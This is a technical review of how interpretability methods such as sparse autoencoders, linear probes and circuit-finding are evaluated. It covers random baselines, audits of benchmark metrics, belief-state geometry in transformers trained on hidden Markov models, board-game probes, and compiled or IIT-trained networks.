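Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three baselines that have the same architecture. The first baseline freezes the decoder's directions at random values and trains only the encoder. The second freezes the encoder's weights and trains the thresholds and the decoder. The third trains everything but keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

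In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines reach an explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85 for the full SAE, 0.87 against 0.90 on AutoInterp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, as measured by RAVEL. But these figures take the best baseline for each score. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds, show how the individual baselines did:

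| | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the full SAE on every metric. The baseline that ties with it on RAVEL scores 13 points lower on five-unit probing, and the baseline that comes closest to it on probing scores 17 points lower on RAVEL.

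The paper also reports significance tests for every baseline, across both SAE designs and all three layers it studied. The full SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-unit probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The remaining 19 comparisons don't show that the SAE and the baseline are equal, because a test with only three seeds can easily miss a real difference. The AutoInterp comparison uses a single run and 200 units per SAE. In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin repeatedly scored one SAE with 200 units and found a standard deviation of 0.010, so a gap of 0.03 between two runs is only about twice what one would expect from noise.

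On the other two layers, RAVEL barely separates working SAEs from broken ones. An edit that changes nothing should average about 0.5, because it always fails to change the target fact and always leaves the other facts intact. On Llama-3-8B, full SAEs scored about 0.53. One of the frozen-decoder SAEs on that layer scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and probes on its units did no better than guessing. Since a completely broken SAE came within 0.05 of a working one, a tie between two SAEs on this layer is not informative about either.

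### How random the baselines are

The baseline that does best on RAVEL and AutoInterp is also the least random, because training can tilt each of its directions up to 37 degrees from its random start (a cosine of 0.8). Korznikov and colleagues argue that it still can't learn the model's features, because the chance that any of its 73,728 starting directions has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match but allows a substantial partial match. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature and tilts 37 degrees straight towards it reaches a cosine of $\sin 37° \approx 0.6$. Without any learning, the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only 0.09 with the feature.

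The paper's results suggest that the tilt matters. With uniformly random starting directions and a fully frozen decoder, explained variance was 0.43 and the RAVEL score was 0.56. When each direction could tilt by up to 18 degrees (a minimum cosine of 0.95), explained variance rose to 0.69 and the RAVEL score to 0.68, while the one-unit probing score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. So the SAE that tied on RAVEL had learned a good deal.

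Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because the decoder directions of ordinary SAEs also seem to move little early in training. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. They suggest that SAEs reconstruct well by making small adjustments to random directions. If so, the baseline closely resembles an ordinary SAE, and the two should score similarly whether or not the score is a good measure.

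The frozen decoder is a stricter test, but not for scores that depend only on when units fire. Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each unit kept its firing pattern but received another unit's direction. The scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and AutoInterp did not change, while TPP and SCR fell to about zero and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The first three scores ignore the decoder, so a baseline with random directions still has the trained encoder they measure. The appropriate random baseline for them is a frozen encoder, which did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7 on AutoInterp, whereas the average for a full SAE was 0.90.

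Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, setting its threshold so that as many units fired as in the published SAE. It scored below the published SAE on all six scores he audited. On five-unit probing, it scored 0.74 against the published SAE's 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap with a frozen encoder, 0.73 against 0.85. On AutoInterp, the random SAE scored 0.69 against 0.79. These scores can therefore distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, but a researcher who compared 0.74 only with the 0.5 expected from random guessing would think that the random SAE had learned meaningful features.

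Tests of single units would underrate an SAE that represents a concept with a group of units. Korznikov and colleagues reply to this objection that the best baseline trails the SAE by only 3 to 8% on five-unit probing. However, in five of their six comparisons this gap was larger than the gap for one unit, which gives the objection some support.

### SAEs on random networks

Another check randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its original weights from before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the token embeddings. As a negative control, they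 ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

For each SAE, they scored 100 units with fuzzing, a version of AutoInterp in which a language model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges from the unit's description whether those tokens activate it. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. On the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random networks overlapped at every layer tested, while the noise control stayed near chance (0.5). Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and random networks than between either and the control.

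The control rules out that the judge approves any description. But each token has a consistent vector in both the random and trained networks, and not in the control. Multiplying by a random matrix preserves this structure. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then $Wx = (WD)z$ is a sum with the same sparse strengths $z$ and new directions. An SAE can therefore find units for particular words in a network that has learned nothing, and a description such as "fires on the word *river*" will predict their activity accurately. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each unit's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained model, whereas units in the random ones mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

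Random layers may also add sparse structure. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues took data made from sparse planted features and data that was just Gaussian noise, and passed each through a small random network. Before the network, SAEs could reconstruct the planted data with much sparser codes than the noise. Afterwards, the two were almost equally easy to reconstruct sparsely. A good sparse reconstruction of a network's activations therefore isn't strong evidence that sparse features produced them.

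The descriptions of the random networks' units may be correct. AutoInterp measures whether a unit's activity can be predicted from a description, and a unit that responds to a single word is highly predictable. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. Sparsity alone may account for much of the score, since SAE units are sparse by design, whatever network the SAE is trained on. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports AutoInterp scores of 0.57 to 0.67 for neurons in ordinary small transformers, but 0.87 when a TopK rule kept only the most active neurons. Width made much less difference.

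Random networks don't always score as well as trained ones. On Pythia-70M they scored noticeably lower, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work by Anthropic on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the procedure for writing and scoring descriptions. That explanation is compatible with the paper's claim, which is about the scores. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained models may capture much more than SAEs on random ones.

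### What a tie shows

Suppose 95% of SAEs that have found a model's features would score at least 0.85 on AutoInterp, and 90% of SAEs that haven't found them would too. A score that high then multiplies the odds that an SAE has found the features by $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$, so a researcher who thought this was 50% likely should move to 51%. If only 5% of the unsuccessful SAEs scored that high, the odds would be multiplied by 19, and she should move to 95%.

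When a random baseline ties with the SAE, the score hardly raises a researcher's confidence that the SAE worked, but it doesn't lower it either. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". If the SAE beats the baseline, that shows only that training changed something that affects the score, which could be as simple as better detection of single words.

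A full SAE can tie with the baseline because the score is insensitive or because the SAE is no better. Telling these two explanations apart requires an SAE known to be good, and there isn't one for a real model.

### The scores on planted features

Chanin's audit avoids this problem by using the planted features of SynthSAEBench. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 units each, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels. He added three SAEs with random weights or a shuffled decoder, and the oracle SAE, which is correct by construction. He then built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. AutoInterp and RAVEL need real language, so he could not test them this way. The scores on which random networks and partly frozen SAEs come closest to a tie have therefore not been checked against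 planted features.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A correlation of 1 means that the score ranks the SAEs exactly by how well they recover the true directions. The negative controls use features too rare for SAEs of this size to learn, so a good score should correlate only weakly with MCC on them.

| Score | Features the SAE could learn | Negative control |
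|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 unit | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, 16 units | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP, 10 units removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 500 units removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 units removed | 0.65 | none possible |
| SCR, 500 units removed | −0.64 | none possible |

Sparse probing does best, but its scores soon approach their maximum. With 16 units, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On harder tasks that combined two or three features, its correlation with MCC rose to 0.87. Sparse probing doesn't track F1, which measures whether units fire at the right times. The 16-unit version on single features had a correlation of −0.22 with F1. Chanin explains that the probe can set a separate threshold for each unit, so it doesn't penalise a unit that often fires weakly when it shouldn't. He counts a score as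 valid if it tracks either MCC or F1, which is a lenient standard.

At its standard setting, TPP doesn't track MCC at all, and it tracks MCC better on features that the SAE shouldn't contain. SCR at its standard setting ranks the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although it looks acceptable without the oracle. This may be because the oracle stores the unwanted feature in one or two units. Removing those units deletes the feature completely, so the other eight or nine removals can only delete something else. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten units would avoid this damage. The same reasoning would explain why the correlation turns negative when the test removes hundreds of units.

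All these results come from one generator. On versions with slightly different feature frequencies or strengths, SCR's correlation with MCC among trained SAEs ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin considers this range too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each version had only five trained SAEs. With five items, the rank correlation between two unrelated lists has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the range is weaker evidence against SCR than the oracle's low rank is.

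### Noise and training curves

Even a valid score is of little use if it varies more between runs than between SAEs. Chanin scored one published SAE five times with different random seeds. From the standard deviation $s$ of those runs, he calculated how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the 95% level:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

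The threshold is 0.004 for RAVEL, 0.008 for five-unit sae-probes, 0.016 for AutoInterp with 1,000 units, and 0.035 for one-unit sparse probing. For TPP with 50 units removed, it is 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094. These thresholds account only for the noise in scoring an existing SAE, and training a second SAE with a new seed adds more.

Chanin also tracked the scores during training on Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels each. With 50 or more units removed, both TPP and SCR fell during training for all four SAEs. At its standard setting, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin takes this as a clear sign that the scores are faulty, because training should improve an SAE. But it may not always do so, since training lowers the loss, and the example of the dog and the golden retriever showed that a lower loss can come with a less accurate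 dictionary. For SCR, a faulty score is the likelier explanation, because SCR also failed on planted features. For TPP the evidence conflicts, since with 500 units removed it rose with MCC on the synthetic data but fell during training on the real model.

Chanin measured how well each score separates SAEs by dividing its spread across the four SAEs by its typical fluctuation from one training snapshot to the next. Reconstruction error was the most stable measure, with a ratio of 14, but it is also the least informative about whether the directions are right. The ratio was 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 4 for one-unit sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for AutoInterp.

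Those four SAEs differ greatly, whereas papers on new designs often compare close variants. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one unit, and sae-probes with five units. On several of the remaining scores, including one-unit sparse probing and SCR at its standard setting, each seed produced a different winner. Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR and building tests with many more data sets, as sae-probes does.

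## Small transformers trained on hidden-state sequences and board games

Generated activations contain exactly the features that an experimenter puts there, but a trained network may represent the variables behind its training data in a way the experimenter didn't choose, or not at all. To test methods on real networks, researchers therefore train small transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, to predict the next token in sequences generated by a process whose hidden state they know. They then check whether a method can find that hidden state in the activations.

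### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. The next state and the token depend only on the current state. The coin task is an HMM with two states, one for each position of the switch.

An ideal observer, who knows the HMM's probabilities but sees only its tokens, keeps a probability for each state, given the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is the belief state. Suppose there are two states, A and B, each of which persists to the next step with probability 0.9. A emits "0" with probability 0.8, and B does so with probability 0.3. Starting from even odds, the observer sees a "0". The probability of A rises to

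$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73.$$

Before the next token arrives, the state may have changed, so the probability of A for the next step is $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.27 \approx 0.68$. In general, if $b_i$ is the belief in state $i$, $E_i(x)$ the probability that state $i$ emits token $x$, and $T_{ij}$ the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, the new belief is

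$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,E_i(x)\,T_{ij}}{\sum_i b_i\,E_i(x)}.$$

As with the coin flips, the order of the tokens matters. The belief in A for the next step is 0.40 after "0" then "1", but 0.51 after "1" then "0".

### Reading beliefs from activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) argued that a network trained to predict the next token should come to represent this belief. Their main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about this process consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an ideal observer passes through form a fractal. They trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations on sequences of ten tokens, then fitted a linear regression from its final-layer activations to the ideal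 observer's beliefs. The regression's output closely reproduced the fractal.

They repeated the analysis at different points in training and found that the fractal emerged gradually as the regression error fell, so the architecture alone didn't produce it. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, the error was similar. They also shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, and the regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The shuffling shows that the regression can't produce a fractal from unrelated data, but activations that stored only the last few tokens would also pass this control.

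Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network's next-token predictions could explain the result. This process repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Because the second bit is random, an observer who knows her place in the cycle makes the same prediction whether the first bit was 0 or 1, but she has to remember the first bit to predict the third. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the beliefs they read from the network with distances between the true beliefs, and found an R-squared (the share of variance explained) of 0.95. With distances between next-token predictions, it was only 0.31. The activations therefore contained information about the hidden state that can't be inferred from the next-token prediction, although the regression found it only when given all the layers together.

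Even if the regression had failed, the network might still have had this information. Shai and colleagues point to a transformer with hand-set weights that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They did not test whether their own network uses the beliefs they found.

### Why the last few tokens nearly fix the belief

None of these controls compares the activations with the recent tokens, which can be a strong baseline because older tokens soon have little effect on the belief about an HMM's current state. In the two-state example, if two observers start with different beliefs and see the same tokens, each token multiplies both observers' odds by the same factor, so the gap between their log odds stays the same. Accounting for a possible change of state then shrinks the gap by at least a fifth. After ten tokens, at most 11% of the original gap remains, so someone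 who sees only those ten tokens will have nearly the same belief as someone who has seen the whole sequence.

Transformers trained on such data also weight recent tokens most heavily. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined the attention weights of small transformers, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. On variants of the three-state process, the weights depended almost entirely on the distance between positions. In one variant, each step further back multiplied the weight by about 0.55, so moving four places back cut it to about 9%. This matched the rate at which information about the hidden state fades in that HMM.

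### Markovian Circuit Tracing

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) makes the missing comparisons, using an untrained transformer and the last four tokens as baselines. It is a small, single-author study with five random seeds per setting. The HMM has four hidden states and six symbols. Its transition probabilities are the same in all three settings, but the symbols reveal the state clearly in the easy setting, less clearly in the medium one and hardly at all in the hard one. For example, if all four states are equally likely at first, seeing the third symbol raises the probability of the second state from 25% to 85% in the easy setting, 72% in the medium one and 36% in the hard one.

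For each setting, X trained five two-layer transformers, stopping each once its prediction loss was within 0.02 nats of the ideal observer's. He then fitted a linear probe to predict the ideal observer's beliefs from the activations. The probe reached an R-squared of 0.925 in the easy setting, 0.849 in the medium one and 0.777 in the hard one.

In a second test, X checked whether the activations fall into groups that behave like the HMM's states. He sorted them into four clusters with K-means and matched each cluster to a hidden state using labeled data. On new sequences, he counted how often one cluster followed another and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. He measured the error in both tests with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different.

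| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief error** | | | |
| Trained transformer | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Last four tokens | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |
| **Transition error** | | | |
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| SAE on the trained transformer | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
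| Clusters of four-token histories | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

Training made no reliable difference to how well a probe recovered beliefs in any setting, and a probe given only the last four tokens did better than the probe on the trained network. Its lead is proportionally largest in the hard setting, probably because each symbol there shifts the belief only slightly. The effects of small shifts are approximately additive, so a linear function of the recent tokens comes close to the exact belief. An R-squared of 0.925 therefore isn't evidence that the network learned to track the hidden state.

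Training reduced the error on transitions only in the medium setting, where the trained network had a lower error than the untrained one for all five seeds, by 0.049 on average. In the easy setting the difference was indistinguishable from noise, and in the hard setting the clusters did no better than random states. X repeated the experiment with a second set of transition probabilities and again found larger errors as the symbols became less informative, but he reports no results for an untrained network in that version.

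The token baseline for transitions is too weak to be useful, because it does much worse than random states. K-means probably groups four-token histories by the symbol in one particular place, and that symbol moves one place at the next step. A better baseline would group positions by their last symbol alone, and its expected error can be calculated from the published probabilities. Combining the six symbols into four groups that fit the states reasonably well gives a transition error of about 0.10 in the easy setting and 0.17 in the medium one, both lower than the trained network's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because choosing the groups requires knowing the emission probabilities, which K-means didn't have. Still, the last symbol could account for everything the clusters recovered, including the improvement from training in the medium setting.

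In the hard setting, the networks may never have learned to track the hidden states, so the failure to find states in them is weak evidence about the method. Knowing the hidden state would improve prediction of the next symbol by only about 0.019 nats over always giving the six symbols' overall frequencies, so a network that ignored its input could meet the stopping rule of 0.02 nats.

X also tested whether the clusters matter for the network's output. He replaced the activation at one position with one from another sequence and measured how far the prediction moved. In the easy setting, the average shift was 0.236 when the new activation came from a different cluster and 0.009 when it came from the same one. The figures were 0.080 and 0.007 in the medium setting, and 0.003 and 0.001 in the hard one. Similarly, replacing an activation with a cluster's average moved the prediction towards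 what the matching hidden state would emit in the easy and medium settings, but in the hard setting the wrong cluster worked almost as well as the right one.

These swaps are weaker evidence than they appear. X took the activations from what is, by the usual numbering of layers, the output of the network's last layer. That output alone determines the prediction at its position, so swapping it gives the other sequence's prediction. The test shows that positions in the same cluster have similar predictions, which would also be true if the clusters reflected only the last symbol. Swapping activations between positions with the same last symbol but different earlier ones would be more informative.

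The SAE didn't reduce the transition error in any setting and increased it in two. X trained the SAE for only two passes over the activations from 480 sequences of 40 tokens, so the result may reflect the short training more than the method.

The transformers had little training too. With 1,200 sequences and batches of 256, the limit of 30 passes allows about 150 updates, if a batch means 256 sequences. Shai and colleagues trained theirs for a million epochs on newly generated sequences, and the belief error fell during training. X's results show how high a linear probe can score on a network that has learned very little, but they don't contradict the results of Shai and colleagues.

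### A latent variable planted in ordinary text

HMM sequences don't resemble natural language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) hides an HMM in English prose. Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B write ordinary documents while he pushed its activations, at every token, along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The choice of direction is the latent variable. At each token, it stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to a neighbouring state on a ring of eight, so it changes about every 20 tokens.

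Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens and trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on them from scratch. He also computed the beliefs of an ideal observer, who knows the ring and the probability Gemma assigns to each token under each of the eight directions. The ideal observer identifies the current direction 76% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible.

A probe on the trained network's best layer predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R-squared of 0.49, and its most probable direction was right 58% of the time. Jerpelea trained two control networks to find out what produced these scores. The first, trained on text he hadn't steered, represented the beliefs poorly, although a probe on it still guessed the direction better than chance, since the eight directions also occur in normal text. The second was trained on text steered along the same directions for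 equally long stretches, but each change went to one of the other seven states at random. On the ring documents, a probe on this network reached an R-squared of 0.41 and identified the direction 52% of the time.

Most of the main network's score therefore comes from recognising which direction is active, and that doesn't require knowledge of the ring. The remaining 0.08 may come from knowing which states can follow which. Jerpelea checked this by scoring only the part of each document before the first change, where knowing the ring gives no advantage. The main network and the second control performed equally well there. This fits his explanation, but he trained only one network of each kind, so how much the 0.08 gap would vary between runs is unknown.

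The second control also helped test whether the network arranges the eight states in a ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, and in some layers the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. But a network that retains information about recent text would produce a ring anyway. Just after a change, its activations still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so each state's average shifts towards those of its neighbours. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first change, the visible ring disappeared.

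He then searched for a ring in any plane of the activation space. The best fit to the true order explained 38% of the variance between the eight averages, only modestly above the average over all possible orders, which is exactly two sevenths, or 29%. But the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 orders, while in both control networks it ranked near the middle. The ring is probably real, but it accounts for a small part of how the network represents the states.

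### Searching a language model for beliefs

Nobody knows what the hidden states are in an existing language model, or whether there are any. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) uses an SAE to search for them. The method groups SAE units whose directions lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace, then fits a shape with a few corners, such as a triangle, to each group's activity. Each corner represents a possible hidden state, and a point's position between the corners represents a belief.

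Levinson first tested the method on a small transformer trained on data from five known, independent hidden processes. Each of the 432 possible tokens encoded one symbol from every process. The method found a separate group of SAE units for each process. The groups predicted the beliefs about the hidden states with an R-squared between 0.31 and 0.89, averaging 0.61. These figures are for the best of many settings, and Levinson reports no comparison with an untrained network or random groups.

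In Gemma-2-9B, a larger language model, 13 groups of SAE units had a suitable shape. Levinson also grouped the units at random, keeping the group sizes the same, and three of these null groups passed the same screening. If a group encodes a belief, its coordinates together should predict the next token better than any single unit does. Five of the 13 real groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples. According to the reported figures, none of the three null groups passed, although a table caption contradicts this.

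Five of the 13 real groups passed and none of the three null groups did, which is weak evidence. If the five passes were distributed at random among the 16 groups, all three null groups would fail 29% of the time. Levinson's extremely small p-values come from comparing predictions for 50 tokens within one group, so they don't measure how often a null group would pass. Steering the model towards a chosen corner separated real from null groups even less well, with scores of 0.12 to 0.42 for real groups and 0.15 to 0.36 for null ones. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and regards the lack of text with known hidden states as the main obstacle.

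### Chess and Othello

Board games provide a richer hidden state that is still known exactly. A transformer trained on lists of moves is not given the board, but it needs to infer something about the position to predict legal moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two such networks to score SAEs. One was trained on 16 million human chess games, and the other on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Whether a given type of piece is on a given square is one yes-or-no property, which makes 768 properties in chess and 128 in Othello.

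The first score, coverage, is the F1 score of the SAE unit that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. The second, board reconstruction, can use several units to detect one property. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used 1,000 games to list the properties that each unit indicates with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was present whenever at least one of its units fired, and computed F1 for the whole board. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each board game and report the best results.

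| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs on networks with random weights did far worse than those on trained networks, whereas Heap and colleagues found near-ties when they used automated descriptions. A board score is based on particular facts about the position, so it is much better than automated descriptions at separating what the network learned from what was already present in its input.

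Coverage in Othello is less convincing than it looks because most properties are common. On average over a game, about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied, so each colour is on a given square about 27% of the time. An always-on detector would therefore have an average F1 of about 0.4, compared with 0.27 for the random network and 0.52 for the trained network. In chess, each property is present about 3% of the time on average, so the same detector would score at most about 0.06. Board reconstruction avoids the problem because an always-on detector can't reach the required 95% precision.

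Linear probes recover nearly all of the board from the activations. Combinations of SAE units recover most of it, but few board properties correspond to a single unit. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that their SAEs miss some of the information in the network. The larger dictionaries also had better board scores, although the two sizes scored equally on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction.

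A probe can read the board almost perfectly from a network that relies partly on memorised sequences, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network understands the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work on a network trained on Othello championship games. The network could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced were invalid.

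Cao and colleagues looked for signs of the rules in the network trained on random legal games. They inserted illegal moves into games and tried to detect them without labels, by comparing how much the activations changed from one turn to the next before and after each move. Their score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then measured the same changes in the units of eight SAE designs. Several did better than the original activations, and the best, a Gated SAE, reached 75%. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a unit fires and how strongly.

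The comparison leaves out a black-box baseline that could be hard to beat, which is to flag any move to which the network assigned a very low probability. The network learned from games in which every legal move is equally likely, and it gives all the illegal moves together a probability of at most about 7%, even near the end of a game. The detector in the SAE's units would need to beat this baseline to be useful for finding illegal moves, though it could still provide information about how the activations change.

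### Percolation data and hierarchical latent variables

The hidden state in these tasks lacks the kind of hierarchy that SynthSAEBench builds into artificial activations. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) builds a hierarchy into the training data, so that a network has to learn it.

Percolation theory studies the clusters that form when the sites of a grid are filled at random. An infinite cluster appears once the density of filled sites passes a critical value. At that value, clusters of every size occur, though larger ones are rarer, and each has a branching shape that looks similar at every scale. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson use these critical clusters as data sets, with each site as a data point. They join the points in random order and, at each join, add a latent variable shared by all the points it connects.

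Take four points, a, b, c and d. Joining a to b creates a latent variable for that pair, joining c to d creates another, and joining b to c creates one for all four. Each point also has a latent variable of its own. All these variables get random values, and the number the network must predict for point a is

$$y_a = \frac{z_{abcd} + z_{ab} + z_a}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

The generator places neighbouring points near each other in a 100-dimensional space and gives the network only these coordinates. It can build a cluster in time almost proportional to the number of points, so experimenters can make the data sets very large.

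In the first experiments, a three-block network trained on either a single cluster of 200,000 points or a mixture of clusters. It reached an R-squared of 0.94 on the single cluster and 0.88 on the mixture, compared with 0.51 and 0.39 for a linear regression on the coordinates. A second baseline, which copied the answer of the nearest other point, scored 0.94 on the single cluster and 0.86 on the mixture. Copying computes none of the latent variables, so the network's accuracy doesn't show that it learned the hierarchy.

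Linear probes gave more direct evidence, predicting individual latent variables more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw coordinates. The advantage was largest for latent variables shared by few points, perhaps because the coordinates already reveal the broad groups. The probes were about equally accurate in every block, with no sign that the network builds up the hierarchy layer by layer.

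Probes on the network's activations may beat probes on the raw coordinates because the hidden layers are wider, rather than because of training. The coordinates have 100 dimensions, while the hidden layer of each block has 1,024 or 2,048, and even random nonlinear combinations of the coordinates would give a linear probe more features to use. Probes were more accurate on these hidden layers than on the narrower activations passed between blocks. Running the same probes on an untrained network would show how much the width contributes. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson present the experiments as a proof of concept and haven't yet tested SAEs on the data. They suggest checking whether the planted hierarchy causes feature absorption. This would test whether absorption occurs when a network learns the hierarchy from data, as well as when activations are designed to contain it.

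## Networks built to run a known algorithm

When a transformer learns a board game, the experimenter knows the position on the board but not how the network computes it. To test methods that look for circuits, she can build a network that runs a known program, either by writing the weights from the program or by training the network to follow it.

### Compiling a program into weights

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Tracr turns operations that act on each token separately into MLPs, and operations that gather information from other positions into attention heads.

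One of these programs computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to the current position. For the input "a x x b", the marks are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the output is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

In the compiled network, every possible token and every position has its own dimension. The first MLP reads the dimension for "x" and writes the mark into a dimension reserved for it. The first layer's attention heads are unused because they run before that MLP. In the second layer, an attention head gives equal weight to the current position and all earlier ones. At the third position each weight is 1/3, so the head writes $(0+1+1)/3 = 2/3$ into another reserved dimension, which the network outputs. The second MLP does nothing. The circuit therefore consists of the first MLP, one head in the second layer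 and the connections they use.

A network built to run a known algorithm is too tidy to be a good test. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it has no superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH*. A researcher could find much of the circuit by listing the components whose weights aren't all zero, but she would learn nothing about an ordinary network from doing so. Lindner and colleagues also compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

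### Training a network to follow a program

The second route is interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses patching during training. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by computing $a+b$ and then adding $c$, and the experimenter has assigned $a+b$ to one component of the network. A training step works as follows:

1. Take two inputs, a base such as (2, 3, 4) and a source such as (6, 5, 1).
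2. Run the algorithm on the source and record $a+b = 11$.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but replace its $a+b$ with 11. The answer is now $11+4 = 15$.
4. Make the same swap in the network by copying the assigned component's activation from the source run into the base run.
5. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to 15.

The correct answers for the two inputs are 9 and 12, so the network can't get 15 by solving either problem. The assigned component has to carry $a+b$, and the rest of the network has to use it. The tiny adding network described earlier, whose first unit held the sum of two inputs without affecting the output, would still answer 9 and be penalized. A second loss term trains the network to give correct answers when nothing has been swapped.

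IIT does not constrain components without an assigned role. Gupta and colleagues consider a network that must compute $3x+2$ with three components, only one of which is in the circuit. That component might do the whole calculation while one spare component adds $x$ and the other subtracts it. The network would pass every IIT test, but swapping either spare component alone would change its output.

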